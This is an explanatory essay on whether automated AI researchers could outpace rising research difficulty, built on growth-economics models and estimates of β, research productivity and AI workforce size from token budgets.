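# Can automated researchers outpace the rising difficulty of research?

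## The question and the basic model of research

An automated researcher is an AI system that can do work that otherwise requires a trained scientist or engineer: proposing ideas, running experiments, interpreting the results and deciding what to try next. People are interested in such systems partly because, in many fields, each advance takes more research effort than the last. This is an old problem, and people have dealt with it mostly by adding researchers, who take decades to raise and educate. An AI company can train a model once and then run it on every chip it can get. The supply of researchers might therefore grow far faster than it ever has, and the question is whether it would grow fast enough to outpace the rising difficulty of research.

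The question is most pressing in AI research and development (R&D), because its product can itself do research. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) use "intelligence explosion" to mean an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. They think preliminary evidence suggests that one is possible. They also list obstacles: ideas that get harder to find, limits on computing power and data, tasks that resist automation, and processes that take time, such as long training runs.

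In July 2025, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology held a workshop for people from AI companies, government, universities and civil society. Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Builds AI*, reported no consensus on whether AI progress would speed up or level off. They added that new data might not settle the disagreement, because the two camps start from different assumptions about how AI research works. It therefore helps to write those assumptions down, and economists have an equation for doing so.

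### Training, running and copying

A large AI model is a very long list of numbers, called weights. During training, the developer's chips process huge amounts of text, code and practice problems, and adjust the weights little by little until the model performs well. The computation this takes is called training compute. The developer can then store the weights as a file. Running the model is called inference, in which chips use the weights to compute an answer to a request, and the computation this takes is called inference compute. A copy of an AI researcher is one running instance of the trained model, and many copies can run at once from the same weights.

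Jones (2021), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, uses a spreadsheet program as an example of a nonrival good. Once it has been written, a million workers can use it at the same time. Computers are rival, because a million workers need a million of them. An AI researcher is partly nonrival and partly rival. It can be copied without repeating the training, but every copy occupies chips while it works. Human scientists each have to be educated from scratch.

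Chan and colleagues estimate that a single leading developer's chips could run an AI workforce equivalent to at least millions of top human researchers. The estimate relies on the large assumption that expert-level systems will cost about as much to run as today's systems.

### The law of motion

A law of motion is a rule for how fast something changes, given where it stands now. For research, the version in Ord (2026), *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, is:

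dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

A battery makes the symbols concrete.

- A is the level of the technology, here the energy that a battery stores per kilogram. dA/dt is the amount by which A rises per year.
- L is the number of effective researchers: research labour in units of an average human researcher, whether people or AI systems supply it. An engineer who gets twice as much done as the average counts as two.
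- δ (delta) is a scale factor for how much one researcher achieves. A team with better laboratory equipment has a higher δ than an equally large team without it.
- λ (lambda) measures how strongly the pace of progress responds to more researchers at one time. If two laboratories unknowingly test the same material, the second adds little. With λ = 1, twice the researchers make twice the progress; with λ = 0.5 they make only about 41 percent more. Ord calls this the stepping-on-toes effect.
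- β (beta) measures how fast further proportional improvements get harder as the technology advances. Early battery chemists could try the obvious materials, and their successors have to search among the rest. Ord's name for this is fishing-out, as in a pond where the easy catch has gone.

For AI research, A stands for the quality or efficiency of AI software. Software can improve by doing the same task with less computation or by doing tasks that earlier systems could not do at all, and Chan and colleagues concede that nobody knows how to weigh the two in a single number. Many modellers include only efficiency. Ord points out that this models an explosion of labour rather than of intelligence, though he regards it as something of a lower bound, since AI systems could also work on becoming more intelligent. L has a similar weakness, because a great many mediocre researchers may be no substitute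 for one genius.

Dividing both sides of the equation by A turns it into a statement about percentage growth:

growth rate of A = δ L^λ / A^β

Research effort is the numerator of the fraction and accumulated difficulty is the denominator. Suppose a firm keeps 1,000 battery engineers, λ and β both equal 1, and batteries initially improve at 10 percent a year. The numerator stays fixed while the denominator rises with every improvement. The engineers add the same absolute amount each year, which is a shrinking percentage of the battery's performance. The first doubling takes ten years, the next takes twenty and the one after that takes forty. Jones solves the equation and shows that A depends on all the research done so far. Progress therefore never stops, because a constant team keeps adding to that total. But for any β above zero the growth rate falls towards zero, so a fixed number of researchers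 cannot sustain exponential growth.

To hold the pace at 10 percent, the firm needs 2,000 engineers by the time the battery has doubled and 4,000 by the time it has doubled again. In other words, its staff has to grow by 10 percent a year. The general rule follows from the fraction, which stays constant only if top and bottom grow at the same rate. The top grows at λ times the growth rate of researchers, and the bottom at β times the growth rate of the technology. Hence, in the long run:

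growth rate of A = λ × (growth rate of L) / β

If β is 2 instead of 1, the same 10 percent growth in staff produces 5 percent growth in the technology. If λ is also 0.5, growth is 2.5 percent. The economy or the firm tends towards this rate by itself. When the technology improves faster than this, difficulty rises faster than effort and growth slows. The opposite happens when it improves more slowly.

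The ratio λ/β is called the returns to research effort, written r. It is roughly the number of times the technology doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles.

Research productivity is the growth rate of the technology divided by the number of effective researchers, and it falls even on the steady path. In the battery firm, it halves each time the staff doubles, while batteries keep improving by 10 percent a year. Progress can stay steady despite falling research productivity as long as the number of researchers keeps growing.

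### How two lines of thought met

The idea of machines that do research on machines predates the equation. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, the statistician Good (1962) imagined educating a machine, teaching it how it was built and asking it to design a larger and far more economical one. He wrote that an "explosive development in science" would follow, meaning progress far faster than any science had yet seen, and guessed that this would happen in 1978. An editor's note printed with the essay objected that some scientific problems might be so intractable that even a very good artificial intelligence would take a very long time over them.

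The name came three years later, in Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). The passage Ord quotes defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would result. This is a good argument that the loop exists, but it gives no reason to think that each turn is as easy as the one before. The model represents this change in difficulty with β.

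Economists arrived at β differently, through models of economic growth. In the leading models of around 1990, the economy's growth rate was proportional to the number of researchers, which amounts to setting β to zero. These models implied that a growing population would produce ever faster growth. Jones (1995) argued in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth* that the record of the industrialised countries contradicts this, and modified the model. The resulting theory is called "semi-endogenous" growth theory because research inside the model still produces growth, but the long-run rate depends on factors the model takes as given, chiefly population growth.

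Rival theorists soon proposed a way to keep growth going without more people. In their theory, a larger population develops more kinds of product, so the number of researchers per product stays level and each product improves at a steady rate. Jones (1998), in *Growth*, replied that this works only if the number of products rises exactly in proportion to population. Their theory also requires β to be zero within each product line, but later studies of single technologies, which Jones reviewed in 2021, found it above zero in essentially every case. The semi-endogenous version has held up better, though the evidence for it comes from economies that grow by a few percent a year, far below the speeds at issue with AI.

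Ord recounts that computer scientists, among them Ray Solomonoff in 1985 and Hans Moravec around 2000, had already written equations in which AI labour speeds up the improvement of chips. More recent work puts Good's loop into Jones's equation; Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, are an example. A single substitution joins the two. Let A be the efficiency with which AI software uses chips, and let C be the computing power available for running AI researchers. If AI systems do all the research, then in suitable units:

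L = C × A

If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many copies of an automated researcher. Increases in software efficiency, A, therefore raise the number of researchers, L, whereas in Jones's model new researchers come from births and schools.

### Three claims about acceleration

People who predict that AI will accelerate research can mean different things. Researchers at the AI evaluator METR (2026) found that people used "recursive self-improvement" to mean any feedback from AI to AI development, feedback strong enough to produce faster-than-exponential growth, or progress that needs no humans at all. The researchers stopped using it as a technical term. The law of motion distinguishes more clearly between a one-off jump in research effort, faster growth in effort, and growth that reinforces itself.

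Suppose a laboratory with 1,000 researchers acquires AI systems that do the work of another 9,000, and afterwards its effective workforce grows at the same rate as before. The jump speeds up progress at first, but research then becomes harder, and the technology's growth rate falls back to where it was. The level of the technology remains higher, and if λ and β are both 1, it ends up ten times as high as it would otherwise have been.

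Growth can take a long time to fall back to its long-run rate. Jones considers an economy whose technology would grow by 1 percent a year in the long run and in which some change, such as a larger share of people in research, has lifted growth to 2 percent. Half of the extra growth is gone after 14 years if β is 3, after 41 years if β is 1, and after 203 years if β is 0.2. The United States may be an example, since its growth looked permanent for decades but came mostly from one-off gains. Income per person there has grown by 2 percent a year since 1950. By Jones's rough accounting, population growth supplied only about 0.3 percentage points of that, and most of the rest came from longer schooling, a rising share of people in research and a better allocation of talent, none of which can continue to increase forever.

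The same fade is much quicker in a fast-moving field, because the half-life is inversely proportional to the underlying growth rate. If the long-run rate were 100 percent a year instead of 1 percent, and a jump doubled it, the half-life would be about five months instead of 41 years.

Faster growth in effort has a more durable result. Suppose an AI company adds chips every year, so that its effective workforce grows by 50 percent a year, compared with 5 percent when its researchers were human. Under the steady-growth rule, the technology eventually improves ten times as fast as before, and keeps improving at that constant rate as long as the workforce keeps growing by 50 percent a year. This requires no feedback, because investors pay for the extra researchers. When the company stops adding chips, its workforce stops growing and progress slows.

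Growth can reinforce itself without new chips. With C fixed, better software supplies more or better AI researchers, who improve the software again. This is the software feedback loop, and whether it speeds up or dies away depends on how λ compares with β. Automating every research task does not by itself settle which happens. A fully automated laboratory with a high β would make a burst of progress and then slow down over a long period. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), by nine economists, two of them at METR, criticises some writers for assuming that full automation settles the question. It uses the term "self-sustaining acceleration" only for the case in which AI systems suffice to speed up AI progress without any growth in outside inputs such as human labour or training compute.

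Under all three claims, an outsider would at first see AI progress speed up in much the same way. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) illustrates this with a reproduction number, like that of an epidemic, which compares the strength of the feedback with the rate at which further progress gets harder. When the number is above 1, small improvements compound from one development cycle to the next. An AI developer could cross that threshold before any acceleration became visible, and could also progress very fast without crossing it. So even if a company correctly reports that its research has doubled in speed, any of the three claims could still be true. Choosing between them requires knowing where the extra research effort comes from and how large β is.

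## How fast research gets harder

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) made the most detailed attempt to measure how quickly research gets harder, in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* They examined computer chips, crops, medicine, individual firms and the US economy as a whole, and concluded that research productivity was falling sharply almost everywhere. Their 2017 working paper of the same title gives the value of β that each case implies.

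"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" studies narrow fields, such as a single crop or a single kind of chip, because data at that level can test the rival theory that research is being spread over more and more product lines, which national statistics cannot do.

### Counting ideas and researchers

Nobody knows how to count ideas, so Bloom and colleagues define an idea by its effect. Each idea improves a technology by a fixed percentage, so the technology's growth rate measures the number of ideas produced in a year. They call this definition convenient and say a more accurate title for their paper would have been "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?"

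The number of effective researchers is research spending divided by the wage of highly educated workers. Clancy's review for the OECD, *Are ideas getting harder to find?*, gives an example. Suppose an industry spends $20 million on research in 1950, when a scientist earns $20,000 a year, and $80 million in 2000, when a scientist earns $80,000. It has 1,000 effective researchers in both years. If half the money goes on equipment and materials, the industry employs only 500 scientists but still has 1,000 effective researchers by this measure.

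Dividing by wages has the advantage that less talented recruits add less to the total, because they earn less. One weakness is that the wage series covers male college graduates, whose average ability may fall as more people attend college. Bloom and colleagues repeated the calculations using income per person instead of wages and got similar results.

For automated research, it matters more that spending includes equipment, because the estimates describe what happens when an industry expands its staff and laboratories together. A company that added copies of an AI researcher without adding equipment for their experiments could expect less progress.

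### What they found

**Chips.** Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a processor doubles about every two years, a continuous growth rate of 35 percent a year. Bloom and colleagues added up the research budgets of 30 semiconductor firms and 11 equipment makers. Where a firm was a conglomerate, they used patents to estimate how much of its budget went to semiconductors. Between 1971 and 2014, the number of effective researchers rose 18-fold while transistor counts kept growing at about 35 percent a year, so research productivity fell 18-fold.

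**Crops.** American yields of corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat roughly doubled between 1960 and 2015. Research effort grew much faster. For corn, it rose 23-fold from 1969 to 2009 counting only work on better seeds, and about fivefold including work on crop protection, such as herbicides and pesticides. Research productivity generally declined, with the one exception of cotton, where it rose slightly when crop protection is included.

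**Medicine.** Drug companies' research effort rose ninefold between 1970 and 2014, but the number of new drugs US regulators approve each year shows little trend. For cancer and heart disease, Bloom and colleagues compared the years of life saved by falling death rates with the number of scientific publications or clinical trials. Each published cancer trial corresponded to more than eight years of life saved per 100,000 people in 1985, but just over one in 2006. The productivity of cancer research had risen from 1975 to the mid-1980s, so a field can get easier for a while before it gets harder.

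**Firms.** Among 469 listed US companies with sales data spanning three decades, research effort rose 3.8-fold and research productivity fell 9.2-fold. The sample leaves out periods when a firm's sales shrank, but counting them as very slow growth changed the result little. The published version of the paper adds census data on manufacturers. Bui's 2025 lecture slides on the paper, titled *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, report that research productivity in those data fell by 7.8 percent a year, or by 6 percent when research effort was measured in scientists instead of dollars.

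**The US economy.** Here the measure of technology is total factor productivity (TFP), the part of economic output that the amounts of labour and capital do not explain. Since the 1930s, research effort has risen 23-fold while TFP growth has slowed somewhat, so research productivity has fallen by a factor of 41, halving about every 13 years.

Bloom and colleagues calculate β by dividing the yearly fall in research productivity by the yearly growth of the technology. They set λ to 1, so r is 1/β.

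| Field | Yearly change in research productivity | β | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chips, 1971–2014 | −6.8% | 0.2 | 5 |
| Corn, 1969–2009 | −9.9% (−6.2%) | 7.2 (4.5) | 0.1 (0.2) |
| Soybeans, 1969–2009 | −7.3% (−4.4%) | 6.3 (3.8) | 0.2 (0.3) |
| Cotton, 1969–2009 | −3.4% (+1.3%) | 2.5 (−0.9) | 0.4 (none) |
| Wheat, 1969–2009 | −6.1% (−3.3%) | 6.8 (3.7) | 0.1 (0.3) |
| New drugs, 1970–2015 | −3.5% | none | none |
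| Cancer, per clinical trial, 1975–2006 | −5.1% | none | none |
| Breast cancer, per clinical trial, 1975–2006 | −10.1% | none | none |
| Heart disease, per clinical trial, 1968–2011 | −7.2% | none | none |
| Firms, by sales, three decades | −11.1% | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| Firms, by market value, three decades | −9.2% | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| Firms, by employment, three decades | −14.5% | 1.8 | 0.6 |
| Firms, by sales per worker, three decades | −4.5% | 1.1 | 0.9 |
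| US economy, 1930–2015 | −5.3% | 3.4 | 0.3 |

The figures in brackets for crops include research on crop protection. Medicine has no β because its output is measured in drugs or years of life instead of percentages.

Research gets harder much faster in some fields than in others. Each time the level of technology doubles, keeping up the same percentage growth takes 2^β times as many researchers. That is 15 percent more for chips, about 11 times as many for the whole economy, and nearly 150 times as many for corn on the seed-only measure.

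These values assume that λ is 1, but economists disagree about its true value. When Bloom and colleagues set it to 0.75, most of the declines shrank to roughly three quarters of their former size. For chips, β falls from 0.2 to about 0.15, but r stays at about 5 because λ falls in the same proportion. Wherever the number of researchers and the level of technology both grow steadily, their growth rates are enough to calculate r but not to determine λ and β separately.

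### The puzzle of the chip data

Chips have the lowest positive β in the table and by far the highest r, even though research productivity in the field fell 18-fold. These results are consistent because the 18-fold figure doesn't account for how much chips improved over the same period.

From 1971 to 2014, transistor count doubled every two years, or more than 21 times in all. The research workforce grew 18-fold, which is slightly more than four doublings, so each doubling of the workforce came with about five doublings of transistor count. In the economy as a whole, each doubling of research effort came with about a third of a doubling of TFP. Research productivity fell at similar rates, about 7 percent a year for chips and 5 percent for the whole economy, but chips improved more than twenty times as fast as TFP.

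With λ at 1 and β at 0.2, the 1971 workforce alone would have achieved about ten doublings by 2014, a thousandfold improvement, while growth slowed from 35 percent a year to about 9 percent. The researchers added after 1971 account for the other eleven doublings.

Falling research productivity is thus largely a result of growing research effort. Bloom and colleagues suggest that because nearly every industry can use better chips, demand for them grew fast enough to justify hiring ever more researchers, even as each contributed less. A steep fall in research productivity may simply mean that a field was worth a great deal of effort, and the returns to that effort can still be high. Carl Shulman, who writes about the consequences of advanced AI, has used the same data to argue that automated research could accelerate.

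The figure of 5 depends partly on whose research is counted. The narrowest count of the whole industry gives an 8-fold rise in effort and an r of about 7, and the broadest gives a 26-fold rise and an r between 4 and 5. Counting Intel alone gives a 347-fold fall in research productivity, but Intel was a tiny start-up in 1971, with 0.4 percent of the industry's research spending. Even this extreme measure gives an r of about 2.6.

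The estimate of β could also be wrong in either direction. If chip designers received increasing help from other sciences, such as materials research, their own efforts achieved less than the estimate implies, and β should be higher. But Clancy reports an objection by Henry Kressel that much of the industry's research goes into goals other than transistor density, such as energy efficiency. Counting all of it as research on density makes β too high.

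### Harder by what standard?

When the working paper appeared, the economist DeLong (2017), in *Should-Read*, accepted that ideas were getting harder to find under the paper's definition, but asked why the benchmark should be constant percentage growth from a constant team. Alston and Pardey (2022) challenge the same benchmark in *Are Ideas Really Getting Harder to Find*, mainly with evidence from American agriculture.

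The natural alternative is that research gets harder only if a constant team adds less each year in absolute terms. Clancy illustrates the difference with corn. Between 1980 and 2008, US agricultural research stayed roughly constant and yields rose by about 1.5 bushels per acre every year, from around 100 to 150, so growth slowed from 1.5 to 1 percent a year. Corn research therefore got harder when measured by percentage growth, but not when measured by bushels added per acre.

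With λ at 1, the first standard corresponds to a β of 0 and the second to a β of 1, the value in the battery example. DeLong's question affects which value should be the dividing line but doesn't change the estimates of β. By the second, absolute standard, chips became easier to improve, crops (on most estimates) and the whole economy still became harder to improve, and firms are close to the line. This standard is also more useful for automated research, because a software feedback loop speeds up only if β is below λ.

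In Clancy's corn example, constant research produces constant absolute gains, which implies a β of 1, while the table gives 4.5 or 7.2. The values differ because Clancy uses agricultural research as a whole and Bloom and colleagues use spending on corn. Clancy warns that the actual calculations are less simple than the example, but β is still a rough number, because it can change this much with the choice of budget.

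*Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"* is a longer critique by Guzey, Rischel and colleagues. They point out that the chip result depends on how an idea is defined. Research productivity fell 18-fold if each idea adds a fixed percentage of transistors, but it rose 64,197-fold if each idea adds a fixed number, because chips were gaining transistors over a million times faster in 2014 than in 1971.

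This is a fair complaint about the word "idea", and about articles in which the economists told general readers that original ideas were getting more expensive, but it doesn't change β. Transistor counts rose about 1.16 million-fold while the number of researchers rose 18-fold, and a β of 0.21 reproduces both of Guzey's figures exactly, because they describe the same curve.

The criticism is more serious for medicine, where Bloom and colleagues switched from percentage gains to absolute ones, reasoning that life expectancy tends to rise in a straight line. Guzey and colleagues object that crop yields also rose in a straight line, yet Bloom and colleagues kept the percentage measure for them. Guzey and colleagues also argue that choosing whichever measure makes past progress look steady means that research productivity has to fall whenever the number of researchers rises, however fast the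 field is advancing. They calculate that medical research productivity fell 1.9-fold under a percentage measure, but rose 1.2-fold if life expectancy rises with the logarithm of the number of ideas. None of the β values in the table comes from medicine, so none changes, but the medical cases only weakly support a claim about research everywhere.

### New technologies and the whole economy

Guzey and colleagues argue that much progress consists of replacing one technology with another, so each technology could have diminishing returns while technology in general does not. For example, somebody measuring progress in computing a century ago would have studied relays or vacuum tubes and missed the transistor. If this argument is right, a β estimated from a single technology is too high for any goal that researchers can reach by switching to another one.

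The economists respond by looking at broader measures, which include the gains from new inventions. β is about 1 for firms, which can move to new products, and 3.4 for the whole economy. The figure for the whole economy is higher than most of the firm measures and far higher than the figure for chips. New technologies have evidently not kept aggregate research productivity constant.

Guzey and colleagues reply that TFP is a terrible measure of innovation, and it does have serious faults. Clancy cites work by Dietrich Vollrath that attributes part of the slowdown in TFP since 2000 to causes that have little to do with technology, such as people spending more on services and moving house less. But the slowdown accounts for less than a factor of 2 in the 41-fold fall. Even if the whole slowdown had such causes, β would drop only to about 2.9.

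It would matter more if TFP had understated technological progress all along. If technology really improved by 3 percent a year instead of 1.5, β would halve to about 1.7. For β to fall below 1, technology would have to have improved by more than 5 percent a year since the 1930s.

According to Bui's summary of the published paper, the economists answer the mismeasurement objection by pointing out that research effort doubles every 10 to 15 years in their data. If research productivity had stayed constant, the true growth rate of technology would have doubled just as often, and an error of constant size could not hide that acceleration. This argument seems to me too strong to dismiss, but it only shows that β is above zero. A constant error can still make the estimate of β several times too large or too small.

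### Are the returns to R&D rising?

Ando, Bessen and Wang (2025), in *The Rising Returns to R&D*, reach the opposite conclusion about American manufacturing, that ideas are not getting harder to find. They begin by noting that if research productivity inside firms were falling by 8 to 10 percent a year, managers should notice and cut their research budgets, but managers have raised them instead. Their doubt is reasonable, even though the chip industry shows that research budgets can grow while productivity falls if demand is strong enough.

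Using confidential census data from 1976 to 2018, they estimate how much a firm's revenue rises when its research stock rises by 1 percent. They also call this elasticity β, but it is unrelated to the β in the law of motion. The elasticity has increased substantially since 1976, and the extra revenue from an additional dollar of research stock has about doubled since the 1970s.

Both sets of findings can be true. If one firm has a research stock of $100 million and another has $1 billion, and each gains 1 percent in revenue by enlarging its stock by a tenth, the elasticity is the same for both. But the first firm pays $10 million for that gain and the second pays $100 million, so the second firm's research is a tenth as productive by the measure of Bloom and colleagues. As firms' research stocks grow, the elasticity can hold steady or even rise while growth per researcher falls.

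Ando and colleagues also suggest why growth is slow even though research is effective. A firm should keep investing in research until the return on the last dollar just covers its cost. That cost consists of interest, the after-tax price of research and the value lost as old research becomes obsolete. Interest and after-tax prices have fallen while returns have doubled, so they infer that obsolescence has sped up. The likely cause is competition from rivals. Nokia, for example, dropped its low-end smartphone development when Apple and Google had better products. In a later abstract, Ando and colleagues add that faster obsolescence slows the build-up of research capital and reduces its contribution to productivity growth.

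If this is right, the β of about 1 for firms is too high as a measure of how hard it is to find improvements, because a firm also loses sales when its competitors find some. The paper gives no corrected figure. The estimates for chips and crops would not change, since a better seed raises the yield per acre whichever company sells it. Growth per researcher across the whole economy has fallen either way, but the reason would be different. That could matter for AI, because a developer that uses better software to run more AI researchers keeps that benefit even if a rival's product overtakes its own.

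Patent data support the same conclusion as the census data. *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* uses 45 years of patents from US firms and reports that patents per unit of research input have been increasing. If every patent represented the same amount of progress, β would be zero or below. But patents vary enormously in importance, and patents per unit of input would also rise if firms were patenting smaller steps.

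Measures of science are less encouraging. Clancy notes that before the 1970s nearly 90 percent of Nobel Prizes in the sciences went to discoveries from the preceding 20 years, compared with about half today. The number of distinct phrases in equally large samples of paper titles, which roughly tracks the number of concepts under study, grew for most of the period after 1900 but has been declining since 2005. Neither measure gives a value for β. Overall, Clancy judges that the two sides agree on most of the data, and that constant percentage progress has nearly always required growing effort.

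### Why research gets harder

None of these estimates identifies why research gets harder, and a β measured on human researchers applies to AI researchers only if the cause does too. The most obvious possible cause is a limited supply of easy improvements, in which case an AI researcher would face the same β as a person. Other possible causes are institutional. Clancy lists companies withdrawing from basic science, an ageing scientific workforce, and careers that depend on citations. Bloom and colleagues add that established firms may be spending more of their research budgets on defending their market position. AI researchers might avoid some of these problems, and then the historical β would overstate how fast research gets harder for them.

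Another possible cause is the time it takes to educate researchers. Bloom and colleagues cite Benjamin Jones, who found in 2009 that inventors were getting their first patent at older ages and working in larger teams. Jones attributes this to each generation having more to learn before it can add anything new. Copies of a trained model would not have to repeat that learning.

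## How quickly researchers can be added: human training and AI copies

It takes more than a quarter of a century to raise and educate a researcher. *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"* (Benjamin Jones, 2008) reports that Nobel laureates in physics, chemistry, medicine and economics were on average 26.5 when they earned their highest degree and 38.6 when they did their prize-winning work. (Benjamin Jones is a different economist from the Jones of the growth model.) Governments can add researchers within a few years by funding more doctoral places, and companies can do so by hiring people away from other work, but enlarging the population they recruit from takes a generation.

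### The burden of knowledge

Each generation has more to learn than the last, which Benjamin Jones calls the burden of knowledge. People can respond by studying longer, or by specializing and working in teams. The microprocessor, for example, took a team. Ted Hoff had the idea and developed it with Stan Mazor, but neither really knew how to turn it into a working chip. They needed Federico Faggin, who was probably the only person in the world who knew how.

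Jones tested the argument on about two million US patents from 1975 to 1999. The average number of inventors per patent rose from 1.73 to 2.33. Solo inventors became about 6 percent less likely per decade to switch fields between consecutive patents. Among people who first patented between the ages of 25 and 35, the average age at first patent rose by 0.66 years per decade. The age data are the weakest, because patents don't record birth dates. Jones looked inventors up on a public records website and found a unique match for only a quarter of those with a known postcode, and the matched inventors were not a random sample.

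Each of these trends could have another cause, but the combination is hard to explain without a growing burden. If people studied for longer while the amount to learn stayed the same, their knowledge should get broader. Instead, inventors were starting later and becoming more specialised.

Jones also found that teams are larger and inventors more specialised in fields where each patent builds on more earlier patents, but inventors in those fields are no older at their first patent. Jones attributes this to people choosing their field. If one field required many more years of study for the same income, fewer people would enter it, so its entrants study for about as long as people in other fields and learn a narrower part of the subject.

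Starting later also shortens careers. *Great Inventions Come Later in Life*, a National Bureau of Economic Research summary of Jones's research, reports that the mean age at which people make great discoveries and inventions rose by five or six years over a century, or about eight after adjusting for nationality and field. In *Age and Great Invention* (2008), Jones reports that great innovators have become less productive when young and don't make up for it after middle age.

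In Jones's model, the burden of knowledge slows growth much as a shortage of easy ideas does. Economic data alone therefore can't show how much of the historical β comes from the limits of human learning, which would matter less for AI researchers.

It is less clear whether AI research has its own burden of knowledge. In *Are New Ideas in AI Getting Harder to Find?*, Harrison (2024) examined 5,186 papers from 12 long-standing AI journals and conferences and 1,422 widely cited preprints, published between 1983 and 2023. Authors and references per paper both increased, most steeply among the preprints. A commenter, Aaron Scher, objected that graduate students now have to produce more papers and can do so by collaborating, and that citation customs have changed. Harrison conceded that the original wording was too strong and called the result a weak addition to the evidence from other fields.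 That seems right, since neither measure shows how long anyone had to study.

### The human research workforce

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) uses data from Bloom and colleagues to estimate that the number of effective human researchers grows by at most 4 percent a year. At that rate, the workforce doubles in about 18 years. World population grows by only about 1 percent a year, and more slowly over time, so most of the increase has to come from a rising share of people working in research.

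A single field can grow faster by drawing people from others. Chip research grew 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, which is nearly 7 percent a year, or a doubling every ten years. Chan and colleagues write that the number of US researchers took seven decades to grow 100-fold, which also implies about 7 percent a year. At the 4 percent a year that MacAskill and Moorhouse use, 100-fold growth would take 117 years.

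The world has roughly ten million researchers, about one person in 800, which seems to leave plenty of room for more. But not everyone can do research at the frontier, and those with the most talent for it tend to go into research first. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite work by Ekerdt and Wu which finds that the average ability of researchers has declined as a larger share of people has gone into research. Ekerdt and Wu attribute to this about half of what looks like researchers getting in each other's way. If they are right, λ should be closer to 1 for AI researchers, because the ten-millionth copy of a model is as able as the first. (Identical copies may still duplicate one another's work.)

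Large numbers can't always make up for ability, either. In 1999 Garry Kasparov won a game of chess against "the world", a team of tens of thousands of people who voted on moves that four world-class players suggested.

### One education for every copy

For an AI researcher, training takes the place of school and university. Chan and colleagues note that a training run can take three months or more. Training is also expensive. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, shows in its dashboard *Trends in AI* (2026) that the computation used to train leading language models is growing fivefold a year and the cost is growing 3.5-fold.

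But the developer pays for training only once, and further copies cost little beyond the use of the chips. If a training run costs $1 billion, the training cost per copy is $1,000 for a million copies and $100 for ten million. Retraining can also pass a new skill to every copy, whereas a human expert has to teach one student after another. The number of AI researchers therefore depends mainly on how many copies the available chips can run.

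### How many researchers the chips could run

AI models read and write text in tokens, which average about three-quarters of a word. Chan and colleagues count AI researchers by dividing the tokens a developer can generate in a day by the tokens needed for a day's research.

They estimate that OpenAI alone has enough chips for about 10^13 tokens (ten trillion) a day. For the second number they use RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks on which models produced an average of 5 × 10^5 tokens (half a million) in runs of up to eight hours. Hence:

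10^13 tokens a day ÷ (5 × 10^5 tokens per researcher-day) = 2 × 10^7 researchers

That is 20 million, about twice the number of human researchers in the world. Chan and colleagues say the tokens per researcher-day could be ten times higher or lower, which gives a range from 2 million to 200 million.

Their method comes from Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (2025), which applied it to work in general. Epoch AI estimated the number of tokens in two ways. First, it estimated that OpenAI's chips for running models were equivalent to 480,000 Nvidia H100s, a widely used AI chip, and calculated that they could produce between 10 and 100 trillion tokens a day. Second, it multiplied the roughly 4 billion messages ChatGPT was sending each day by an assumed 4,000 tokens per message, then added a quarter for other software that uses the model, which gives 20 trillion tokens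 a day. The combined estimate was 19 trillion a day.

Epoch AI also measured a working day in tokens in two ways. One is based on the speed of human thought, about 380 words a minute, which comes to 240,000 tokens in eight hours. The other is based on software tasks, where OpenAI's GPT-5 used between 100,000 and a million tokens for work that takes a person one hour, or 0.8 to 8 million for a full day.

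| Basis of the estimate | Tokens a day | Tokens per working day | Workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI research tasks (Chan and colleagues) | 10 trillion | 500,000 | 20 million |
| Human thinking speed (Epoch AI) | 19 trillion | 240,000 | 80 million |
| Software tasks (Epoch AI) | 19 trillion | 0.8–8 million | 2.4–24 million |
| Computing power of a human brain (Epoch AI) | – | – | about 100,000 |

Epoch AI's overall estimate was 7 million workers, with a 90 percent interval from 400,000 to 300 million. This is within a factor of three of Chan and colleagues' 20 million, but the two estimates aren't independent, because both use the same method and similar data.

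The last row uses an older approach, which Epoch AI includes for comparison. It assumes that a digital worker needs as much computing power as a human brain, around 10^15 operations per second. At normal thinking speed, that is at least 200 times as many operations per token as Epoch AI assumes for GPT-5.

The head count depends on three assumptions: expert-level systems have the same running costs as today's systems, an eight-hour run by a model counts as a day's work by a person even when the person would have achieved more, and every chip that runs models is used for research, with none left for customers.

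The number would still be large even if these assumptions were badly wrong. Epoch AI puts the total staff of the leading AI companies at around 10,000, including people who aren't researchers. If an expert-level system needed 100 times as much computation for a day's work, the AI workforce would fall from 20 million to 200,000, which is still 20 times that staff. It would have to need 2,000 times as much computation to bring the AI workforce down to 10,000.

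### Working hours and thinking speed

The estimates count researcher-days of work, not the number of copies running at one time. An AI system can work around the clock, so a copy working at human speed would complete three eight-hour researcher-days every day, and about 7 million copies could do the work of 20 million people. Copies can also work through weekends and holidays, so 20 million researcher-days every day for a year would equal the yearly work of about 32 million people who each work 230 days.

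Copies can also think faster than people. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario published in 2025, projected that by the end of 2027 a leading company would use 6 percent of its computing power to run about a million copies at 50 times human thinking speed. That is as much thinking as 50 million copies would do at human speed. A company can choose between many slower copies and fewer faster ones. The faster ones may be more useful when each step of a project depends on the last, but thinking faster does not shorten the time an experiment takes to run.

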